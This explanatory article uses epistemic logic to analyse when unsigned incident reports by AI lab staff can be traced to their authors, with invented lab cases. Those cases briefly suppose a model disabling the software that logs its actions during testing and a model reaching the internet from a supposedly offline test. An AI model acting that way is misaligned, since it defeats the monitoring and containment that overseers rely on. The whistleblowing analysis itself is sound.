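# Do anonymous incident reports from AI lab staff stay anonymous?

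## What is an anonymous incident report, and who is it meant to be anonymous to?

An anonymous incident report is an account of a safety problem that reaches its recipient without the author's name. At AI labs, also called frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, the problem may be a model that behaves dangerously in testing or a release that breaks the company's own rules. The examples in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) include noncompliance with the company's safety framework and gaps in how it tests and launches models. According to Transformer's article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), such dangers can arise inside a company long before it releases anything, so outsiders depend on staff to hear of them. But few employees see any given problem, so a reader who knows which employees saw it may be able to work out who wrote the report.

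In an invented example, Ada evaluates models at an AI lab. In 6 of 50 runs of one test, a new model switches off the software that records its actions. She presents the result at a meeting to two fellow evaluators, Ben and Chloe, and their manager, Dev, who is drafting the risk report, the company's account of how dangerous it thinks the model is. When the team receives the finished report, the result is missing. Ada doesn't know whether Dev forgot it, thought it was a fault in the test, or wanted to hide it. She writes two paragraphs about the result and its omission and sends them unsigned through the company's hotline.

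### Anonymous and confidential reports

Ada might instead have given her name and asked the recipient to keep it quiet. That would be a confidential report, in which the recipient knows the author and promises not to pass the name on. Transparency International's 2017 guide *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* gives much the same definition, but adds that the author may consent to disclosure. Confidentiality depends on the conduct of whoever holds the name, while anonymity depends on what readers can work out, so one is not simply a weaker form of the other.

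The usual objection to anonymity is that nobody can go back to an unnamed author with questions, and the author never hears what came of the report. In *Confidential vs anonymous reporting*, the British reporting service CIRAS gives these reasons for taking only confidential reports. Newer channels largely solve this problem. OpenAI's hotline lets compliance staff exchange messages with an author whose name they do not have, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox for the same purpose. Another drawback is harder to fix with technology. If Ada's employer punishes her, she may want to show that she made the report, and Transparency International notes that anonymous authors may have no document linking them to what they disclosed.

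Neither arrangement prevents Ada from being identified by what she wrote. Transparency International warns that as more people learn of a report, its content may allow them to trace it to the person who made it. A compliance officer who keeps Ada's name secret can still show her two paragraphs to someone who recognises the test.

### Anonymous to whom?

In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientists Halpern and O'Neill ask three questions about any attempt to hide information: what needs to be hidden, from whom, and how well. They define an act as anonymous only with respect to a particular observer. For Ada, the observers are the recipient of the report, her colleagues, her managers and, if the story gets out, the public.

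Readers of a report differ in their background knowledge, meaning what each of them knew before it arrived. Suppose the lab employs 2,000 people, forty of them can open evaluation results, and everyone assumes Dev did not report his own draft. Each reader then has a set of possible authors, the people that reader cannot rule out.

| Reader | Background knowledge | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|
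| Member of the public who reads a news story | The author works at the lab | 2,000 employees |
| Compliance officer who receives the report | The author can open evaluation results | 40 employees |
| Dev, the manager | Who came to the meeting | Ada, Ben, Chloe |
| Ben, a colleague | Who came to the meeting, and that he himself wrote nothing | Ada, Chloe |

The same two paragraphs hide Ada's identity from the public much better than from Ben, but reports tend to reach the people who know most. The compliance officer cannot judge the omission without asking someone who understands the test. At OpenAI, the compliance team reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts, and at a lab like Ada's the obvious expert might be Ben.

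Ada's choice of route determines who reads the report first. An internal hotline, such as OpenAI's Integrity Line, which dates from April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026), sends it to the company's own compliance staff. A regulator's channel takes it outside the company. The European Commission's AI Office opened one at the end of November 2025. It serves employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An independent intermediary helps an insider before, or instead of, a formal report. Through AIWI's *Third Opinion*, for instance, an insider can put questions to outside experts over Tor, a network that conceals where a message comes from. A journalist can make the matter public, as Mills (2026) did in November 2026 with more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too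 unsafe*.

Some of these services do more than carry a message. The non-profit Psst keeps insiders' accounts in an encrypted store and, according to AIWI, contacts them only when two accounts match, to ask whether they would like advice on going forward together. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* contrasts this with SecureDrop, a system that connects anonymous sources with journalists, and explains that speaking as a group better protects each person's identity. Matching helps against readers who would otherwise look for a single author, but it helps less against Dev, who would still have his list of three. Going outside the company doesn't keep the report from him either, because a regulator who investigates or a reporter who asks for comment will probably tell the lab what it says.

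### Counting the possible authors

The size of the set roughly measures how well the author is hidden. As Halpern and O'Neill define it, an act is k-anonymous if the observer must always think it possible that any one of at least k people did it. The k people can differ from one situation to another. Halpern and O'Neill also define the two ends of the scale. Minimal anonymity requires only that the observer not be certain who acted, so the observer may have narrowed the possibilities to Ada and one other person. Total anonymity requires that, as far as the observer knows, anyone in the system other than the observer could have done it.

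The number of possible authors depends on who is reading the report. In *Anonymous Public Announcements*, Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues (2025) require that at least three members of a group could have made an unsigned statement. If only two could have, the one who did not make it knows that the other did. Similarly, Halpern and O'Neill note that a student with one roommate cannot leave dirty dishes anonymously, though a student with two might. Three people could have written Ada's report. Dev sees three possible authors, but Ben is one of the three and can rule himself out, so he sees two. A figure for k therefore means little unless we know whether the reader is among the people it counts.

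The term k-anonymity is also standard in work on databases, where the aim is to hide whose record a row is. Suppose the lab publishes a staff health survey with the names removed. If only one row describes an evaluator aged 41 with eight years at the company, anyone who knows such a person can find that person's answers. Ågotnes and colleagues call protection against this "data anonymity". Ada needs "action anonymity", which means that nobody should be able to tell who performed an act.

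In both cases, k-anonymity requires the row or act to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The publisher of a survey can replace ages with age bands until every row matches enough others. Ada can't control what Dev remembers about the meeting, but she can make her report less specific by writing "a monitoring test" instead of naming the test and the date. This increases the number of people who could have written the report, but also makes it harder to act on. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

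### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Whether a report is anonymous depends on what its reader knows. In logicians' exact sense of the word, a person knows something if it is true in every situation the person cannot rule out. Suppose Chloe comes back to the office at nine in the evening and sees Ben's coat on its hook. Ben may be working upstairs, or he may have gone home without the coat, and Chloe cannot rule out either. She knows the coat is on the hook because it is there in both situations. She does not know where Ben is, since he is upstairs in one and at home in the other.

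Likewise, Dev knows that Ada wrote the report only if she wrote it in every situation he cannot rule out. If he cannot rule out a situation in which Chloe wrote it, he does not know, however unlikely he thinks that situation is. Because this definition of knowledge is so strict, a report can easily count as anonymous. Halpern and O'Neill concede that definitions of this kind offer little comfort to somebody whom the observer thinks 99 per cent likely to be responsible.

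People also know things about what other people know. Suppose Dev tells Ada, Ben and Chloe, one at a time, that the office will close on Friday. All three now know, but each may think the other two don't. If Chloe overhears Dev telling Ben, she knows that Ben knows, but Ben doesn't know that she heard. If Dev then says it aloud with all three in the room, everyone knows about Friday, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), in which each student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late until one of them says so openly. The open statement tells the students nothing new about the instructor, but it changes what they know about one another.

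How Ada shared her result makes a similar difference. At the meeting, everyone who learned of it saw the others learn of it, so it is common knowledge among them who was there. If she had sent separate emails, Ben would not know whether Chloe had received one, or whether Ada had also written to six people on another team. His list of possible authors would be longer and less certain. Logicians make this precise by drawing each possible situation as a point and connecting any two that a given person cannot tell apart.

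### Two meanings of "known intent"

Readers may also reason about what the author wanted, and there the phrase "known intent" can mislead, because it covers two quite separate things.

Calling a report anonymous can mean that everybody knows its author wished to remain unnamed. A missing signature does not always show this. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a class that walks in to find a sentence on the blackboard, written by a student who may never have thought about signing it. An employee who picks the anonymous option on a hotline has made the wish fairly plain, at least to anyone who knows how the report came in. In *Intentionally Anonymous Public Announcements*, a shorter version of this work, Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues list whistleblower reports among their examples. They formally assume it is common knowledge that the author meant to stay anonymous and would have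 spoken only if it was safe. This assumption applies to whoever wrote the statement and does not single out anyone in advance. They find that readers can learn more from a statement under this assumption than without it.

"Known intent" can also mean that people already think one particular colleague is likely to report. Suppose Ada had argued at the meeting that the result must go into the risk report, and had lost her temper when Dev was noncommittal. Dev still couldn't rule out Ben and Chloe, so the number of possible authors would be the same, but he would think of Ada first. The logic of unsigned statements doesn't represent this difference. In its models, a possible author is anyone who knows the content and, in the stricter version, also knows that it is safe to announce. An outspoken employee and a timid one who know the same things are therefore equally good candidates. Halpern and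 O'Neill call the person in Ada's position the "prime suspect" and use probabilities to account for the difference.

Such reputations are probably common among people who report. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all of them try an official channel before going to the press. So by the time an unsigned account reaches a newspaper, several people at the company may have heard its author make the same complaint in person.

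A reputation can also hurt someone who didn't write the report. If Chloe is the one who always objects, Dev may blame her for Ada's report. Ada could still be anonymous by Halpern and O'Neill's definitions, because they chose not to restrict what an observer may believe about people who did not perform the act. They remark that a rule against such suspicion would be closer to "unsuspectibility" than to anonymity.

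## When does background knowledge reveal who wrote an unsigned report?

An unsigned report reveals its author to a reader who already knows that nobody else could have written it. If Ben is certain that only he and Ada saw a test result, and a note about the result appears on the staff message board, he knows that Ada posted it. Cases are harder to work out when readers are unsure who saw what, or what their colleagues know about it. Ågotnes and colleagues provide a method for these cases by extending public announcement logic, a mathematical theory of how public statements change what people know, to cover unsigned statements.

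They call such statements pseudo-anonymous because leaving off a name may or may not hide the author. A plainer name is "unsigned announcement", meaning a true public statement that a member of a group makes without signing it. We assume for now that readers infer nothing from the author's motives.

### How an announcement changes what people know

The theory starts from an epistemic model, which consists of a set of possible situations, the basic facts that hold in each one, and a record of which situations each person cannot tell apart. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this way of interpreting knowledge in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

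The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an example in which Ann and Bob each receive a red or white card and look only at their own. Suppose both cards are red. Ann cannot tell this situation from the one in which she has red and Bob has white. She knows her own card's colour because it is red in both situations. Bob's card differs between them, so she does not know what colour it is. She does know that Bob knows his own colour, because he knows it in both situations.

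Logicians write K_a φ for "person a knows φ", where φ can be any statement, including one about what somebody else knows. As before, this means that φ is true in every situation that a cannot rule out. Nobody can tell a situation apart from itself, so people can never rule out the one they are actually in, and whatever they know is therefore true. People in these models also draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, which real colleagues often fail to do.

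Now Ann says aloud, truthfully, "I have a red card." To find out what everyone knows afterwards, we delete the two situations in which her card is white. Bob could already tell the remaining two apart by looking at his own card, so he now knows both colours. Ann still doesn't know his. Jan Plaza published the first logic of such announcements in 1989. The core rule is still that a public announcement of φ removes every situation in which φ is false and leaves everything else unchanged.

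This works only under strong assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) lists two, that the announcement is true and that everyone accepts it without question, and says they are often unrealistic. A third is that everyone receives the information at the same time and knows that the others do. A post on a staff-wide message board comes reasonably close to meeting this third assumption, but only the compliance staff see a hotline message at first, so the theory applies to the rest of the staff only once its contents circulate.

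### Four ways for the same fact to come out

In another invented case, three people at an AI lab work on a new model: an evaluator (a), a manager (b) and an engineer (c). Let p be the statement that the model reached the open internet during a test that should have kept it offline. If this happened, the evaluator and the manager have both read the file that describes it. The engineer may or may not have opened the file. The manager holds the file's access log, which lists everyone who has opened it.

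There are three possible situations, s, t and u.

| Situation | Is p true? | Who knows p | Who confuses it with another situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Yes | Evaluator, manager, engineer | The evaluator, with t |
| t | Yes | Evaluator, manager | The evaluator, with s; the engineer, with u |
| u | No | Nobody | The engineer, with t |

The evaluator cannot tell s from t because she knows about the incident but not whether the engineer has read about it. The engineer cannot tell t from u because someone who has not opened the file does not know whether there was an incident. The manager can tell all three apart because he can consult the log.

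Suppose first that an outsider makes the incident public, perhaps a cloud company that noticed the traffic. This plain announcement of p deletes u and keeps s and t, so the engineer now knows about the incident in either case, although nobody in the model has spoken. Van Ditmarsch (2020) points out in *To Be Announced* that a "public announcement" in this logic doesn't need an announcer and could be something that everyone sees, such as a light going on.

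If a team member signs an announcement of p, readers learn both p and that the signer knew it, so logicians treat the event as an announcement of K_a p, K_b p or K_c p, depending on who signed. A statement signed by the evaluator deletes only u, but one signed by the engineer also deletes t, because the engineer knows p only in s. The evaluator therefore learns from the engineer's signature that the engineer has read the file.

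A third possibility is an announcement that somebody on the team knows p, with no hint of who. This deletes every situation in which nobody on the team knows p. Only u fits that description, so the result is the same as when the outsider spoke. The results would differ if there were a fourth situation, in which the incident took place but nobody on the team noticed, because only the announcement that somebody knows p would delete it.

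Finally, one of the three might post p anonymously on the message board. Readers learn that somebody knows p, as they would from an announcement of that fact, but the author also knows who wrote the post. If the evaluator wrote it, she knows that she did, and each of the other two knows only that they did not. We can't represent this by deleting situations, because situation s now has to cover three different histories, one for each possible author, and people know different things in each.

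The difference can also affect what people learn about the incident. In a variant of the case, the manager has neither read the file nor seen the log, and cannot rule out s, t or u. If the engineer posts p, the evaluator knows that she didn't write the message and that the manager couldn't have, so she concludes that the engineer wrote it and has therefore read the file. She would have learned nothing from an announcement that somebody knows p, because she knew p herself.

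Suppose that in this changed case the true situation is s and the evaluator posts the message. She still doesn't know whether the engineer has read the file, but the manager thinks she may have just found out, because for all he knows the engineer posted it. No public announcement could leave the two of them in this state. If it left both s and t possible, the evaluator would be unsure in both, and the manager would have no reason to think she had found out. If it ruled out t, she would be certain. Using a larger example, Ågotnes and colleagues prove more generally that some unsigned announcements have effects no public announcement can match. Some public announcements also have effects no unsigned announcement can match, because an outsider can announce something that nobody in the group knows, while a member who posts a message is supposed to know that it is true.

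### The update for an unsigned announcement

Ågotnes and colleagues write φ† for the unsigned announcement of φ. They model it by splitting each situation by author, as well as deleting some situations. In the new situation (s,a), the facts are as in s and a wrote the message. This pair exists only if a knows φ in s.

The rule for who confuses which pairs has two conditions. Person c confuses (s,a) with (t,b) if

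- c confused s with t before the message appeared, and
- c is the author in both pairs or in neither.

The second condition is there because each person knows whether they wrote the message. If c is neither a nor b, this condition holds automatically and only the first one matters.

This is a special case of a more general method, product update, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki devised for events that people observe differently. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's card example, Bob leaves his card face down, goes out of the room, and returns not knowing whether Ann has looked at it. The method pairs each situation with each event that could have happened in it. A person cannot tell two pairs apart if they can tell neither the situations nor the events apart. For an unsigned message, there is one event for each possible author.

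In the original case, where the manager holds the log, the evaluator and the manager both know p in s and in t. The engineer knows it only in s, and nobody knows it in u, where it is false. That gives five pairs: (s,a), (s,b), (s,c), (t,a) and (t,b). The next table applies the rule to each pair and lists the people each colleague cannot rule out as the author.

| What happened | Evaluator's possible authors | Manager's possible authors | Engineer's possible authors |
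|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a): all three knew, the evaluator wrote | She is the author | Evaluator, engineer | Evaluator, manager |
| (s,b): all three knew, the manager wrote | Manager, engineer | He is the author | Evaluator, manager |
| (s,c): all three knew, the engineer wrote | Manager, engineer | Evaluator, engineer | The engineer is the author |
| (t,a): two knew, the evaluator wrote | She is the author | Evaluator | Evaluator, manager |
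| (t,b): two knew, the manager wrote | Manager, engineer | He is the author | Evaluator, manager |

In (s,a), the manager can tell from the log that the situation is s, and he knows that he did not write the message. That leaves (s,a) and (s,c), so he cannot tell whether the evaluator or the engineer wrote it. The engineer also knows that the situation is s and is left with (s,a) and (s,b). The same reasoning applies to (s,b) and (s,c), so whoever writes the message in s, neither colleague can name the author.

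In t, the log shows that the engineer has never opened the file. If the evaluator writes the message, the manager can rule out the engineer because of the log, and himself because he knows he didn't write it. Only (t,a) remains, so he knows the evaluator wrote it. The engineer, who learns of the incident from the message, still can't tell which of the other two wrote it.

If the manager writes the message in t, however, the evaluator cannot name him, although the same two people knew about the incident. Without access to the log, she cannot rule out that the engineer also read the file and wrote the message. The pairs (s,b), (s,c) and (t,b) all remain possible, and they involve two different authors.

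### Exactly when a reader can name the author

The definition implies that a reader c can name a as the author of a message saying φ exactly when c already knew that nobody other than a and c knew φ. If c cannot rule out some situation in which a third person knows φ, then after the message c cannot rule out the pair in which that person wrote it. Only pairs with a as the author remain if c can rule out every such situation.

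Whether a reader can identify the author depends on what the reader knows about other people's knowledge. In t, the evaluator and the manager know the same thing about the model, but the manager also knows that the engineer doesn't know it. This lets him identify the evaluator, while she cannot identify him because she doesn't know what the engineer knows. At a lab, a manager who knows exactly who received a file is therefore a greater threat to the author's anonymity than a colleague who knows just as much about the incident.

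If at least three people in the group know the content of a message, only the author can tell from the message alone who wrote it. For any other reader, at least one person who knows the content is neither that reader nor the author. Because this person does know the content, the reader can't rule out that they know it, and so can't rule out that they wrote the message. This holds even if the readers are unaware that three people know the content.

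This guarantee can fail if readers also ask who would have wanted or dared to write the report. In the earlier case of the missing test result, Dev knew the result too, so the rule gives Ben three possible authors. Ben's list contained only Ada and Chloe because everyone assumed that Dev had not reported his own draft. A modeller could require possible authors to be willing to report φ as well as to know it, but would then have to decide who in the group is willing and who else knows they are willing.

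The content of a message can also narrow down who wrote it, because the author has to know every fact in it. Suppose twelve people know about the internet incident, five know that the lab plans to release the model next week, and only two know both. A message that states both facts has two possible authors. If the author posts the facts in two separate unsigned messages, the first has twelve possible authors and the second has five, because readers cannot assume that one person wrote both. But the two facts together may be what makes the incident worth reporting.

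### Why two possible authors are too few among colleagues

Suppose that the evaluator also sees the log, which shows that the engineer has not opened the file. The evaluator and the manager now both know that the situation is t, so only (t,a) and (t,b) remain possible when a message appears. Whichever of them wrote it, the other knows who did. The writer stays anonymous to the engineer, who cannot tell which of the two did.

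Computer scientists met the same problem when designing systems for anonymous messages. Halpern and O'Neill discuss a puzzle by the cryptographer David Chaum in which three cryptographers at dinner learn that somebody has already paid their bill. Chaum's solution lets them find out whether the payer was one of them or an outside body such as the US National Security Agency, without exposing the payer if it was one of them. If one of them did pay, each of the other two must still think that either of their companions could have paid, and an observer at another table must think that any of the three could have. This would be impossible with only two cryptographers, because once they learned that one of them had paid, the one who had not would know it was the other.

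Even total anonymity, as Halpern and O'Neill define it, gives no protection when there are only two people. An act is totally anonymous if, as far as the observer knows, anyone else could have done it. With two people, the only other person is the one who did it, so the act meets the definition even though the observer knows who was responsible. To prove that total anonymity keeps the observer from being certain who did it, Halpern and O'Neill have to assume that there are at least three people and that at most one of them performed the act.

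Two possible authors may be enough to leave an outsider uncertain. Three are needed when the possible authors also read the message, because each can rule themselves out. This is usually the case when staff at an AI lab report something that happened in their own team. Even then, one of two colleagues can't always tell that the other wrote the message. In t, the evaluator couldn't tell that the manager had written his message because she wrongly thought that a third person might know. Anyone who told her what was in the log would have corrected that mistake and revealed him as the author.

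### What the translation into ordinary epistemic logic means

Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the update for φ†, even with its pairs and its special rule about authors, can be translated into ordinary epistemic logic, which has only basic facts, words such as "not" and "and", and the operators K_a, K_b and so on. Any statement about what will be true after an unsigned announcement is equivalent to a statement about what is true and who knows what beforehand.

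Public announcements have the same property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to translate them. A person will know G after F is announced if and only if, provided F is true, that person already knows that announcing F would make G true. Rules like this move the announcement further into the sentence until it applies only to basic facts. Announcements don't change those facts, so the announcement can then be removed.

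The same can be done by hand for an unsigned message once we fix who writes it. Let r be the statement that the engineer has read the file. Will the evaluator know r after the engineer posts p? The answer is yes exactly when the following formula is true before the post:

K_c p → K_a((K_b p or K_c p) → r)

The formula means that if the engineer knows p, then the evaluator already knows that if either the manager or the engineer knows p, the engineer has read the file. It includes the manager because the evaluator will see only that the author is someone other than herself. In the original case, the formula is false in s because the evaluator cannot rule out t, where the manager knows p and the engineer has not read the file. She therefore won't learn from the message that the engineer has read the file. In the changed case, the manager knows nothing, so t is no longer a counterexample and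 the formula is true. She will then learn that the engineer has read the file, as we found when we worked through the case directly.

Translating a statement with public announcements into one without them can make it much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix E* gives a sequence of statements with announcements in which the length of the nth grows in proportion to n, while its shortest equivalent without announcements has at least 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 20, that is more than a million. This is one reason logicians keep the announcement operators, although they could do without them. Lerouvillois and Straßburger (2026), in *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic*, add that the shorter notation has the same computational complexity as ordinary epistemic logic.

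φ† differs from a public announcement even though it can be translated. The translation replaces a question about the future with one about the present, which may mention each possible author separately. Ågotnes and colleagues note that their language cannot refer directly to the author, so it cannot express "a wrote the message" and we have to read that information off the pairs. In the original three-person case, every statement about p and about who knows what has the same truth value after an unsigned post as after an announcement that somebody knows p, but in one of the five pairs the manager can name the evaluator.

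Exposure can still be checked in advance, because it depends only on what the reader knows before the message appears. The manager in t could work out today that if an unsigned message about the incident goes up tomorrow, he will know who wrote it. The evaluator can follow the same reasoning and find that her manager will identify her in t but not in s, but she cannot tell which of the two she is in. Even after posting, she will not know whether he has identified her, because she still cannot distinguish (s,a) from (t,a).

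## What changes when everyone knows the author wants to stay anonymous?

In situation s of the three-person case, the evaluator, the manager and the engineer all know that the model reached the internet (p). If one of them posts p unsigned and readers infer nothing from the author's motives, neither of the other two can tell who wrote it. But if it is common knowledge that the author wants to stay anonymous and posts only when she knows that it is safe, nobody in s can post.

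The evaluator doesn't know whether the engineer has opened the file. If the engineer hasn't, the manager would see from the access log that the evaluator wrote the post. She therefore doesn't know that posting is safe, so she keeps quiet.

The manager and the engineer both know that the situation is s and that the evaluator cannot rule out t, so they know that she won't post. If one of them posted, the other could rule out the evaluator and themselves, and would know who wrote it. Both can work this out beforehand, so neither posts. Ågotnes and colleagues conclude that no one can safely announce p in s, although three people know p.

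The problem arises because the evaluator is unsure whether the engineer has read the file. If the evaluator could see the log, all three would know that the situation was s, and any of them could post safely. The manager and the engineer would also be hidden if everyone thought the evaluator would post whatever the danger, because each of them could then suspect her. But everyone knows she is cautious, so they rule her out as the author, and her presence does not help hide the other two.

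### What counts as safe

A report is therefore safe only if three people know its content and also know that it is safe. This definition is circular. Ågotnes and colleagues write ▲φ for "φ is safe" and handle the circularity with a fixed point, as logicians usually do.

A set of situations X is a fixed point if, in every situation in X, at least three people each know that φ is true and that the actual situation is in X. The three people can differ from one situation to another. The empty set is always a fixed point, but using it would make nothing safe. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore use the greatest fixed point, which is the largest such set, and ▲φ is true in exactly the situations it contains.

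When there are finitely many situations, we can find this set by starting with all of them and repeating the step until it removes no more. In the three-person case we start with s, t and u. Three people know p only in s, so the first pass removes t and u. In the second pass, we check whether three people know that the situation is s. The manager and the engineer do, but the evaluator still cannot rule out t, so we remove s too. This leaves no situations, so p is not safe in any of the three.

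A situation survives the first pass if three people know φ, the second if three people know that three people know it, and so on. Common knowledge is defined similarly, but with the same group at every level. If any three people have common knowledge of φ, each of them can safely report it.

Ada's test result meets this stronger condition because she presented it at a meeting, and three people remain possible authors even if everyone rules out Dev. But her two paragraphs also mention that the risk report omits the result, and the omission may not meet the condition. If Dev emailed everyone the finished report, Ada may not know whether Ben and Chloe have read it closely enough to notice that the result is missing.

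Two facts can each be safe to report alone but unsafe to report together. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe hear about one fault at a meeting, and Chloe hears about another at a meeting with two engineers. Each fault has three people who could safely report it, but a report of both would identify Chloe, because only she knows about both. If a detailed report is safe, though, any vaguer report that follows from it is also safe.

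### An author who stops too early

Few people would follow this reasoning to its end before writing to a hotline. An author might more plausibly count the colleagues who know about the incident and stop at three. Suppose it is common knowledge that authors post whenever they know that at least three people know p. Ågotnes and colleagues do not discuss this rule, but we can derive its effects by substituting it for the usual condition in their model on who may write.

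In t and u, fewer than three people know p, so nobody posts. In s, the evaluator doesn't post because she cannot rule out t. The manager and the engineer each know that three people know p, and each thinks this makes posting safe, which leaves the pairs (s,b) and (s,c). If either of them posts, the other knows who did it. The evaluator cannot tell which of them posted, but she does learn that the engineer has read the file.

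| What everyone assumes about authors | Who might post in s | Who else can name the author |
|---|---|---|
| They know p | Evaluator, manager, engineer | Nobody |
| They know that three people know p | Manager, engineer | Whichever of these two did not post |
| They know that posting is safe | Nobody | No post appears |

In the middle row, an author who took some care is worse off than one whose motives readers ignore, because that care lets readers rule out the evaluator but isn't enough to warn the other two.

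A reader has to think one step further than the author to exploit this mistake. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) makes such differences exact by giving each person a depth, which is the maximum number of layers of "knows that" in any statement the person can know. The author in the middle row needs to know that three people know p, a statement with one layer. To rule out the evaluator, the engineer needs to know that the evaluator does not know that three people know p. That statement has two layers, so a reader of depth two can expose an author of depth one.

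Experiments suggest that many people stop after a step or two of reasoning about what others know. In the two-person "dirty faces" game, each player sees the other's face but not their own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face can conclude that their own is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face has to wait a round. If the other player hasn't claimed a dirty face by then, that player must also have seen one, so both faces are dirty. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports that around half of the subjects in the first two experiments with games of this kind could not manage two steps of reasoning. Lin also cites an experiment in which subjects still failed when they played against fully rational robots, so doubt about a partner's reasoning does not seem to be the only cause.

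In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested reasoning that unravels much as ▲p does. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office, and both lose a lot of money if only one goes to the canteen. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows the other may arrive at 9:00, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows the other may arrive at 8:50 and reach that conclusion. The same argument applies to every earlier bus, so the only strategy without risk is never to go to the canteen.

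Hardly any of the 802 participants played this way. At 8:50 about half chose the canteen, and at 8:40 about 90 per cent did. When asked what time would be safe if they could agree on one beforehand, roughly three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly said that no time would be safe. Two players who always went to the office, and said they were certain of it, would each have kept $9.80 of their $10 bonus, but the 680 participants recruited online kept $2.36 on average.

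Some participants may have understood the argument but expected that their partner wouldn't. An employee risking a career will also think harder than someone playing for ten dollars. Still, the experiments make the author in the middle row of the table look realistic. They also suggest that many readers would miss the clue. But a lab has many readers, and only one has to think a step further to identify the author.

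### What readers learn from a safe report

Ågotnes and colleagues write φ‡ for an intentionally anonymous announcement of φ. The update is the same as for an ordinary unsigned announcement, φ†, except that the pair (s,a) exists only if a knows in s that φ is safe, whereas φ† requires only that a know φ.

Their first main result is that an announcement of this kind never reveals its author. If a knows that φ is safe, then φ is safe, so at least three people know that it is and could have written the message. Every reader other than a therefore has someone besides a to suspect, as with an ordinary unsigned message that three people could have written. The same argument works in every pair left after the announcement, so it is also common knowledge that only the author knows who the author is.

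The second result is that φ‡ has the same effect as a public announcement of ▲φ, as if an outsider had told everyone that φ was safe to report. Readers therefore learn φ, that at least three people already knew φ, that at least three people knew that at least three knew it, and so on at every level. The equivalence covers the basic facts and what people know about them, but not who wrote the message.

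Because these levels never end, φ‡ cannot be translated into ordinary epistemic logic as φ† could. A formula can require only finitely many levels of "three people know that three people know", and however many it requires, some cases meet them all and are still unsafe. Ågotnes and colleagues show that φ‡ can be translated once we add ▲ to the language.

A case that does end well needs a fourth person, a security analyst. This story adapts one of Ågotnes and colleagues' examples. The manager holds a phone call about the incident. The evaluator joins and hears that a third person is on the line, either the engineer or the analyst, but she doesn't catch which. The others on the call know who is there. Anyone who isn't on the call doesn't know whether it took place or whether there was an incident.

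| Situation | Who is on the call | Does the report of p pass the test for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| v | Evaluator, manager, engineer | Yes |
| w | Evaluator, manager, analyst | Yes |
| y | Evaluator, manager | No, only two people know p |
| x | There was no incident and no call | No, p is false |

The first pass removes x and y, leaving v and w, and the second removes nothing. In v, the manager and the engineer know that the situation is v, and the evaluator knows that it is either v or w, so all three know that it is v or w. In w, the evaluator, the manager and the analyst all know this too. The set of v and w is therefore the greatest fixed point, and p is safe in both.

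The evaluator knows she can post p safely, though she doesn't know which colleagues hide her. In v she is hidden in a group with the manager and the engineer, and in w the analyst takes the engineer's place. Philosophers would say that she knows *de dicto*, but not *de re*, that the report is safe. In the three-person case she was also unsure about a colleague, but one of the situations she considered possible was dangerous, whereas here both are safe.

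Suppose the situation is v and the author posts. The analyst, who was not on the call, learns that there was an incident. If she could infer nothing from the author's motives, she might still think that only the evaluator and the manager had been on the call, as in y. But nobody in y could have posted safely, so she rules it out. Somebody else must have been on the call, and since it was not her, it was the engineer. The post does not mention the engineer, who now knows that the analyst has worked this out. The analyst still cannot tell which of the three wrote the post, but knowing that the author wanted to stay anonymous has allowed her to infer that the engineer was on the call.

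### Facts that nobody can safely report

If authors post only when they know it is safe, their wish to stay anonymous cannot expose them. But some facts then go unreported. In s, three people know about the incident and all three may want to report it, but no one posts on the message board.

If a post does appear in s, the assumption about authors was wrong, and the theory of φ‡ doesn't specify what readers should conclude. The author's anonymity then depends on how readers explain the decision to take the risk. If they think the author counted three possible authors and considered nothing further, the manager and the engineer can identify each other. If they think the author didn't consider safety at all, all three are possible authors again.

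A fact known to only one or two people in the group is never safe to report, however they learned it. AI labs have commercial reasons to limit some facts to a few people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the Financial Times, OpenAI began limiting employees to projects they had specific clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". People working on the model that became o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who had access.

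A larger group does not necessarily make reporting safer, though. If five people with clearance discuss every result together, they have common knowledge of it, and any of them can report it safely. Now suppose forty employees each open an incident file alone, and none can rule out being the only reader. All forty know about the incident, but none knows that even three people do, so none can report it safely. In real life each would guess that others had read the file, but a guess does not count as knowledge here. If readers could infer nothing from the author's wish to stay anonymous, any one of the forty could post unsigned and stay hidden.

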